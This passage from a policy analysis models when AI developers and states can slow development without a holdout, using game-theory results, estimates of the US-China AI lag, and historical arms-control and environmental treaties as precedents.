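Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* in the example were 0.9 instead of 0.5, pacing would become possible at an effective hazard of 0.02, and racing would stop being an equilibrium above 0.05, because the firms would give up little by waiting. But if risk rises steadily with distance, racing remains possible at low risk even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

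Each firm can also deter the other from racing by threatening to race in response. Both pace as long as neither has ever raced, and both race forever once either does. This threat is credible in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, because once one firm is racing, the other does best by racing too. Such a threat was doubtful in the six-developer example, because the developers carrying it out would have hurt themselves.

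This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and revealing it. A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a head start, which it keeps after its rival finds out. With a six-month delay and *g* at 0.5, the head start equals three months of progress at full speed.

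In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. If the hazard in the running example is 0.15 everywhere above the threshold and the firms discount future profits at 0.3 a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay of up to about 22 months. With a hazard of 0.12, the limit is about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Information helps here but is dangerous in the 2016 model because the two models give developers different options. Teams in the 2016 model fix their safety level once and can use information about a rival only to decide how much to skimp, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed later and so can also use it to punish and deter cheating.

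### What a model of two firms leaves out

A two-firm model cannot show whether the remaining firms would keep an agreement after one refuses to slow down, because only one firm remains and it has no one to agree with. With six companies, the other five could still keep an agreement among themselves. A two-firm model also cannot show what happens when several followers catch up at different times. Each would have to slow down once it caught up, and one that didn't would be enough to restart the race.

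A race could well have several followers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns near the top. Beijing could order all the Chinese companies to slow down, so it may be reasonable to count China as one player for a treaty between governments, but it isn't for a pledge between companies.

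Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and agree about the danger beyond it. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cooperated badly as soon as they were unsure of a threshold, so real developers would probably find pacing harder than the model implies. The model also excludes a company that thinks the danger is imaginary. It assumes that the follower's top speed doesn't depend on what the leader does, so the follower can't speed up by copying the leader.

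### When a leading state would pause alone

Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model care only about profit. Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which each choose once between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. If the winner raced, both states face a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner chose the moratorium, they face none. Since a state that chooses the moratorium can still win, the moratorium in this model is closer to a slow and perfectly safe programme than to a halt.

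The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Suppose too that the states are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires, so a small advantage matters a lot. If neither state is ahead, the model's formulas imply that both will race when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

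The result changes when one state has a lead. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states behave alike. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses out of self-interest while the laggard races. This raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. But the frontrunner will probably still win, and win safely, so the chance of catastrophe is only about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both had raced. The frontrunner's pause therefore reduces the risk even though the laggard refuses to pause.

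The same lead makes a joint moratorium harder to reach. Evenly matched states could agree to one once *C* passed 1.6. With the larger lead, the trailing state would not join until *C* reached 3.6, because pausing would leave it almost certain to lose.

The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It cites open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe. These show concern, but not how much of a lead any government would give up.

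### How much an agreement can tolerate from a cheat

A member that cheats gets a head start, and the agreement may survive if the head start is small. Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how small it must be, in *Part III* of their study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". These guarantees are special processors, attached to AI chips, that could prove to outsiders how the chips are being used. In their model, two powers have an agreement that either can secretly break, and both race once the other finds out.

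Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, and either a catastrophe or a defeat is worth 0. Let *U* be the value of winning the race, *p* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* a cheating power's chance of winning if it doesn't. Neither power wants to cheat as long as *U* × (1−*p*) × *q* is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie take *U* as 1.5 and *p* as 0.1, so *q* must stay below 0.74. In an open race, two equal powers would each have about a 0.5 chance of winning. The agreement can therefore hold if a head start raises the cheat's chance from 0.5 to 0.7, but not if it raises it to 0.8. If winning were worth 2, the limit would be only 0.56, and almost any head start would break the agreement. The faster inspectors detect cheating, the closer *q* stays to 0.5.

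The same inequality applies to whether a leading state would join in the first place. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would refuse on these numbers, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is more than 1. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 20 per cent instead of 10, the result would be 0.96 and it would accept. The laggard could also offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader.

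These calculations assume that defeat by a rival power is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather lose to other people than to an AI, and a state that minds defeat less has more reason to risk a race.

The leader is likely to refuse an agreement in Aarne and Petrie's model, while the laggard is likely to refuse in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the models differ on what an agreement does for the laggard. Aarne and Petrie assume that it preserves the present balance of power, which suits a state that would probably lose a race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a moratorium only makes the leader's likely victory safer. A government trying to persuade a laggard to accept a slowdown would therefore have to offer it more than safety.

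### How long a coalition can slow down alone

If the holdout cannot be persuaded, the others can slow down without it for as long as their lead lasts. Suppose the coalition leads by *L* months and slows to a fraction *s* of full speed, while the holdout continues at full speed. Each month the holdout closes 1−*s* months of the gap, so it catches up after *L*/(1−*s*) months.

If the coalition has a six-month lead (*L* = 6) and slows to half speed (*s* = 0.5), the holdout catches up after 12 months. By then the coalition has made progress that would have taken six months at full speed, so slowing down has delayed it by six months. If the coalition stops completely, the holdout catches up after six months, and the delay is again six months. If the coalition continues at nine-tenths of full speed, the holdout needs five years to catch up, but the delay is still six months. As long as both sides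 have the same full speed, the delay equals the lead, and how sharply the coalition slows down affects only how soon the lead runs out.

The answer changes if the holdout is slower. Suppose it works at 0.8 times the coalition's full speed and is behind by six months of the coalition's full-speed work, which would take the holdout seven and a half months. If the coalition slows to 0.4 times its full speed, the holdout catches up after 15 months, and the delay is nine months.

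| Coalition's speed | Holdout's speed | Months until caught | Delay gained, in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 60 | 18 |

Against a slower holdout, a gentle slowdown eventually gains more time than a sharp one. If a coalition slowed only to 0.8 of its original speed, the holdout would never catch up, and the delay would keep growing. But a gentle slowdown takes years to produce the same delay as a sharp one, so it helps little if the dangerous capability is a few months away.

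The calculation assumes that the holdout's speed stays the same. It would catch up sooner if customers, researchers and investors moved to it (the leakage discussed earlier), and later if it had relied on copying the coalition.

### How large the American lead is

Most recent estimates put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of capability. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

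In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Epoch estimated GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. He warned that the lag might grow to as much as nine months.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with current American models, while CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening, but an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

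Other estimates compare open and closed models instead of countries. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute tested only cybersecurity tasks.

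The lag of open models matters most for misuse, because it indicates how soon criminals could run a capable model with its safeguards removed. It is a poorer guide to what Chinese companies can do, because some of them now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

Even with one index, the lag depends on how people calculate it. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months. Such discrepancies arise partly because companies release models every few weeks or months, so the leaders' progress comes in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that matching a trailing model to the next leading model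 above or below it will over- or understate the lag. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both sets of models and measure the distance between the lines.

Some widely reported figures measure gaps in test scores rather than lags in time. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. On an easy test, a model that is a year behind may score almost as well as the best.

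Rankings are no better as a measure of time. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released newer models.

All these measures show how long ago the leaders had the capability that the trailing developer has now. A slowdown depends on how long that developer will take to catch up, which is the same only if it advances as fast as the leaders did. The measures also compare only released models, so they understate the lead of a company that has a much stronger model in private.

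### How much China copies

The main method of copying is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Anthropic says China is close behind because of talent, distillation and loopholes in American controls on chip exports. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants the government to act against distillation.

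Distillation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US House committee that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese companies' papers. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the computing and memory a model needs, and other Chinese companies have adopted it.

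Chinese companies have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023. They could be advancing independently at the same speed, or they could be mostly copying American models, which they can't do until those models exist. The difference would matter if American companies slowed down, because independent rivals would overtake them, while copiers would slow down too.

The earlier arithmetic can also account for copying. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the holdout's progress comes from copying, and that this part shrinks in proportion to the coalition's speed. The delay gained is then *L*/(1−*c*). If *L* is 6 months, the delay rises from 6 months without copying to 10 months when *c* is 0.4 and 30 months when *c* is 0.8. mtslive's *America First* calls for measuring almost exactly this fraction, the proportion of any non-American release that depends on the public capabilities of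 American models. Nobody appears to have a reliable estimate.

American efforts to block distillation may provide some evidence. If the lag grows as copying becomes harder, as Ahmed expects, copying was probably important. But Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, so it will be hard to tell which of the two held them back.

### Whether the United States could pace alone

The case for the United States slowing down alone rests on its lead over China and on China copying American models. If China's progress depends on those models, mtslive argues, an American slowdown might be nearly as effective as a global one, and much quicker to arrange. American companies could also slow their public releases more than their internal research, which would leave less to copy while preserving their lead. mtslive calls this speculation. Slower releases would do little to reduce the danger if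 it comes from models that companies use internally.

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about building the most capable AI than about making models cheap and using them in factories, hospitals and robots. If so, China might not rush to overtake a leader that slowed down. But DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AI with general human-level ability, and a chance to take the lead might change Beijing's priorities.

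Opponents fear what would happen if China caught up. NDTV reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". If a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, even a small chance of losing the lead may be too great a risk.

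In May 2026, four months before its chief executive called for pacing, Anthropic argued that democracies should enlarge their lead. It said tighter restrictions could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate them. In the 2016 race model, too, a bigger lead leaves more room for safety. By the arithmetic above, a lead of 12 to 24 months could also allow a delay of the same length, but only if the United States was willing to use up its lead.

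Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. Aarne and Petrie's model partly supports this, because a laggard that expects to lose a race has good reason to accept an agreement that preserves the present balance. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests the opposite, because the laggard in a lopsided race has less to lose by gambling. China's response probably depends on whether the agreement would keep it permanently behind.

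The United States could use part of its lead to slow down. Suppose it is six months ahead, wants to stay at least two months ahead, and faces a rival that copies nothing and advances at full speed. It could work at half speed for eight months, which would delay its progress by four months. It would have to measure its lead accurately enough to know when to return to full speed, and Epoch's two ways of measuring how far open models lag differ by nearly three months.

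## Which arms agreements lasted without a major power, and which did not?

Governments have often limited their weapons without a major rival's consent. Some of these limits lasted for decades even though the rival was not bound by them, while others collapsed within a few years. The models of AI races suggest some reasons for the difference, such as how far behind the outsider is and how well members can observe its activities. The arms control record covers only states.

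### The Partial Test Ban without France and China

In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They relied on conditional public statements rather than a treaty. France was building its own bomb and did not take part. It tested in February 1960 and three more times by April 1961. The next month the Soviet government warned that it might have to resume testing if France continued. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later.

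France was outside the pause in nuclear testing, but its bombs were probably more of an excuse than a reason for the Soviet Union to end it. Because France was an American ally, Moscow could present French bombs as a gain for the whole Western side. But France had not continued testing when the Soviet Union announced its decision to resume, according to the U.S. State Department's official history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

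Two years later, on 5 August 1963, the same three governments signed a narrower agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses a border. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. Both sides thought they could detect the other kinds of explosion with their own equipment, so they banned only those, without inspections. The treaty took effect that October, after all three governments had ratified it.

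In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy asked the French president not to make an early decision about joining the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. France never signed, and neither did China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty deepened China's split with the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the treaty's three original members never resumed atmospheric tests.

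They could safely ignore the outsiders, which were years behind and mostly learning what the leaders already knew. They could also keep improving their own weapons through underground tests. Kennedy told the Senate that the United States would maintain its arsenal this way and would be ready to resume atmospheric tests if other countries' actions required it. For years afterwards, the United States kept a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific ready for such tests.

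Treaty members could also monitor countries that had not joined. The United States observed French nuclear tests in the Pacific to follow France's progress and learn about the effects of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in the tests, which the treaty forbids, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

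The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a speech from two months before the treaty in which Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Taken literally, that promise would no longer have bound him after China's 1964 test. The treaty contained no such condition. It let a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and no member decided that French or Chinese tests had met that standard.

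The members also got most of what they wanted without the non-members. Radioactive fallout accumulates, so each test that a superpower moved underground reduced the total, whatever France did. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to restrain the superpowers but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

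Countries outside the treaty eventually followed it too. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France announced the next year that it would move its tests underground. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* points out that even North Korea, which never joined, carried out its first three tests underground.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban and its 44 named states

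The governments that negotiated the 1963 treaty said they wanted to end all nuclear tests, but agreeing on a text took another 33 years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, but its entry-into-force clause has kept it from binding anyone. Under that clause, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all the states listed in an annex have ratified it (FAS, *Article XIV*).

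The annex lists 44 states, chosen by a rule reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). A state was included if it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament (the negotiating body in Geneva), took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear reactors. The rule covers Bangladesh and Peru as well as the United States and Russia.

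Britain, China and Russia had insisted on such a clause because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to start. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, says India wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within an agreed period. When they would not, India refused to sign and blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the United Nations, which adopted it by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). Governments had thus given a veto to India, which had already said it would not join.

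By July 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for it to take effect. But nine of the 44 states whose ratification it needs were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which the speaker of the Russian parliament justified by pointing out that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years.

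Even so, testing has nearly stopped. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before the treaty, but have tested only ten times since. India and Pakistan tested four times between them in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty was not the only reason testing stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. The Cold War was over, and all three had enough data from old tests to maintain their weapons without further testing. France and China did not stop until 1996, as the talks were finishing, so the treaty probably had more influence on them.

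The United States also has a selfish reason not to resume nuclear testing. It has conducted over 1,000 tests, while China has conducted about 45. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists expected other countries to respond to a full American test by conducting their own and using the results to catch up. A freeze benefits the leading country if it has already learned most of what it needs from testing.

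The signatories began building a network to monitor the nuclear test ban without waiting for the missing states. More than 90 per cent of its 337 planned facilities are working. They monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network detected all six North Korean tests. Most of the 188 signatories pay little to support it, and they also get tsunami warnings from it.

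But members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, and a dispute in 2026 showed why they might need one. In February the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the explosion to hide it. China denied it. The monitoring network can identify explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. That day it recorded two tremors from much smaller events, 12 seconds apart, but the CTBTO could not determine their cause.

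NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute, examined one of the tremors. The tremor could have been a small earthquake. If it was an explosion, its yield would have been only about three to 15 tonnes of TNT if China had not muffled it, but could have been several hundred tonnes or more if China had. An inspection might have helped to settle whether it was an explosion, but neither China nor its accuser has ratified the treaty that would permit one.

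The remaining commitments are conditional and depend on facts nobody can fully check. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). If each side tests only when it believes the other has tested, a misread tremor could lead both to test. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify the test ban treaty together, so that none of them has to go first.

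In September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, said the experiment was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests. It imitated decoupling, using a large cavity about 300 metres down, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The newspaper added that Washington had not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

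If the treaty had needed only 40 ratifications to enter into force, it would have bound its members by the early 2000s, and they could have inspected one another. But it would still not have bound the United States or China, and Britain and Russia might never have agreed to a treaty on those terms.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states outside it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five countries that had tested one before 1967. It could take effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states had ratified it, which happened in 1970. France and China, the other two permitted nuclear powers, did not join until 1992, though France had promised in 1968 to act as if it were a member.

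India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan developed its own bomb largely in response. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but is widely believed to have had them since the late 1960s. These three programmes did not lead to widespread withdrawals from the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine countries have them.

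The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains why members that had given up nuclear weapons kept to that choice when India and Israel, outside the treaty, had them. Many members did not need their own weapons because a nuclear ally could respond on their behalf, as the United States could for Japan and South Korea. Others had no enemy among the countries outside the treaty. International inspections also gave members some assurance that their neighbours inside it were not secretly preparing to build nuclear weapons as India had.

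North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal took effect. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but South Korea and Japan stayed in the treaty.

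Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have caused it at least as much trouble as non-parties. Iraq and Libya both secretly worked on a bomb while they were members. Some countries that first stayed out later joined. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined in 1991. A country that refuses an agreement in its first year may still join later if the members can keep the agreement going long enough.

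### The naval treaties after Japan left

The naval treaties between the world wars at first included all the leading powers. The Washington Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. The London Treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships, but France and Italy refused the main ones, so those applied only to the United States, Britain and Japan.

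The London negotiators included an *escalator clause*, Article 21, so that members could respond to shipbuilding by the two refusers, France and Italy, without leaving the treaty. A member could build more ships if construction by an outsider threatened its security. It had to tell the other members how many more it needed and why, and they could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

Japan had come to resent its smaller share and demanded equality with the United States and Britain. When they refused, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended it for all. Both treaties expired at the end of 1936.

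The United States, Britain and France tried to continue without Japan. In March 1936 they signed a second London treaty, which abandoned limits on the size of fleets but kept limits on the size of ships. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches if Japan and Italy agreed to do the same, and to 16 inches otherwise. Japan did not agree, so the higher limit applied.

In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships larger than 35,000 tons, and it refused to answer. They raised their limit to 45,000 tons that June. Japan was already building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. War in Europe ended what was left of the treaty in 1939.

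Japan's departure directly caused the naval treaties to collapse, although German rearmament would have strained them anyway. Japan's navy was close enough in strength to the others that its building mattered at once, and the other powers could not see what it was building. They responded step by step, until the limits on their own navies constrained them little. Japan may have misjudged its own interest in leaving. American shipyards could build far more than Japanese ones, so the treaties had held back Japan's strongest rival, and during the war the United States outbuilt Japan many times over.

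### Missile treaties that left out other countries

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had only two original parties, the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, and each side had inspected the other. China was not a party and built up a large force of such missiles. In 2017 the head of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

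The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it left that August. Its formal reason was that Russia had developed a missile the treaty banned, an accusation it had first made publicly in 2014 and that Russia denied. But Trump had also cited China when he announced his intention to leave. John Bolton, his national security adviser, had argued since 2011, before the public accusation against Russia, that the treaty should either include China or end.

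It's hard to say whether China's absence alone would have led the United States to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which lasted 31 years. The United States had stayed in for decades while China's missile force grew, partly because it could still deploy missiles on ships and aircraft. It also stayed for nearly five years after accusing Russia of violating the treaty. Russia's violation gave it a legal case for leaving, and China made the treaty less worth saving.

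The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 also ended over outsiders, though much weaker ones. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, saying that the United States needed such defences against terrorists and hostile states. He had in mind countries such as North Korea, whose missiles were decades behind American ones, but the treaty still prohibited the defence he wanted to build against them. Many of his officials had also long disliked the treaty, and the new threat gave them a better argument for leaving it.

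### Landmines and Russia's neighbours

The Mine Ban Convention prohibits anti-personnel landmines. It took effect in 1999 after 40 states ratified it, and over 160 are now members. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Its supporters preferred a strict ban without these countries to a weaker one with them, and hoped the ban would make the weapon disreputable everywhere.

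For more than two decades, no member left the Mine Ban Convention because the great powers were absent. Finland and Poland both joined in 2012, although Russia had kept millions of mines. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice to leave, citing the growing military threat from Russia. After the required six months, the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it was suspending the convention, although its text does not allow this.

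Russia was the main cause of the withdrawals. It had long refused to join the convention, but its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed what its neighbours expected it to do. Many of them had given up a cheap weapon that they now thought useful for slowing an invading army. Norway also borders Russia but remained a member. The great majority of members are still bound by the convention, and most of them have no reason to fear a Russian attack.

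### What the cases have in common

| Agreement | Main outsiders | How far behind they were | Could members respond within the limits? | Could members check the limits? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test pause, 1958 | France | Years | No | Partly | Ended after three years, France mostly an excuse |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | France, China | Years | Yes, underground | Yes | Still holds |
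| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | India, Pakistan, Israel | Behind the superpowers, ahead of most members | Often, through allies | Yes, with gaps | Still holds, one disputed withdrawal |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Nine of 44 named states | Some not behind at all | Mostly, by simulation | Yes, except small tests | Not in force, but tests are rare |
| Naval treaties, 1922 to 1936 | Japan, after leaving | Close behind | Only by raising the limits | Not once Japan turned secretive | Collapsed after Japan left |
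| INF Treaty, 1987 | China | Ahead in the banned missiles | Partly, from ships and aircraft | Yes at first, later disputed | Ended after 31 years, China one reason |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | North Korea and others | Decades | No | Yes | Ended after 30 years |
| Mine Ban, 1999 | Russia, China, United States | Not behind | Only with other weapons | Weakly | Five of Russia's neighbours left |

An outsider's long lag helps an agreement last but doesn't guarantee it. The Partial Test Ban survived two outsiders that were years behind, while the ABM Treaty fell because of states that were even further behind. Whether members could respond to the outsider without breaking their promises separates the cases more clearly. The nuclear powers could test underground, and Japan could rely on American weapons. But Bush had no permitted way to build the defence he wanted, and the naval powers could match Japan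 only by loosening their treaty until the limits meant little.

Members of an agreement can use inspectors to check one another, but an outsider has not agreed to admit inspectors, so members must monitor it by other means. France could not hide its nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but Japan hid the size of the battleship *Yamato* quite successfully. The ABM Treaty ended even though its monitoring was good and nobody doubted what it prohibited or whether the members had complied.

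The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical weapons in war, is a rough test of this pattern. The United States and Japan signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s. Many members reserved the right to use gas against non-parties or against any country that used it first. In the Second World War, the powers with large stocks of gas did not use it on one another's armies, but Japan used it in China, which could not retaliate. Fear of retaliation may explain this record better than the treaty does, but that also supports the idea that restraint lasts longer when members can retaliate against an outsider.

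A halt in AI development would be harder to protect than the Partial Test Ban. France's bombs could bring it closer to the superpowers, but the superpowers already had thousands of weapons and kept improving them. An AI halt would hold its members at a level that an outsider could reach and then pass. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. An escalator clause would let the members respond, but each use would bring back some of the danger the halt was meant to prevent.

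### The treaties that nobody wrote

Eight treaties and pauses are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. When a refusal would have made a treaty pointless, negotiators often gave up before there was anything to sign. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and no treaty followed. Since 2009 Pakistan has used the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament to block talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. A list of treaties that collapsed would include neither proposal, although a single country's refusal was enough to stop each one.

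The same selection affects what treaties contain. The three powers in 1963 had wanted to ban all tests, but left underground tests out of the ban when they could not agree on inspections. They kept the part that required them to give up the least and that they could enforce without France or China. Its survival is therefore unsurprising, and is only weak evidence about whether the full ban would have survived.

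The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members. It has lasted so far, but none of the nine nuclear powers has disarmed. It may well be stable by the definition used earlier, since its members had no nuclear weapons and gave up little by joining.

Counting surviving treaties therefore understates the harm that refusals do. The comparison between the Partial Test Ban and the naval treaties is less affected, because in both cases major powers went ahead without an important rival. But the outsiders posed very different threats. The test ban's members lost little by letting France and China continue testing for 17 years after 1963, while Japan began building the world's largest battleship less than two years after the naval powers went ahead without it in 1936.

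## How did environmental and tax agreements treat large countries that refused?

Environmental and tax agreements mostly restrict companies, which trade across borders, whereas arms treaties restrict governments' own forces. A country that refuses an environmental or tax agreement can attract the factories or headquarters that the rules drive away. But its companies also want customers and ports in member countries, so the members can put pressure on it. If the country that refuses has a big enough market, it can put the same pressure on the members, as the United States did twice in 2025.

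### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. When governments signed it in September 1987, manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The original terms were mild, requiring rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by about the end of the century and allowing developing countries to wait ten years longer.

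Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven ratifiers together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The United States and the European Community each consumed roughly 30 per cent, so the treaty needed at least one of them and in practice both. American negotiators had at first wanted a 90 per cent threshold, which would have let Japan block the treaty alone. The protocol took effect on the planned date.

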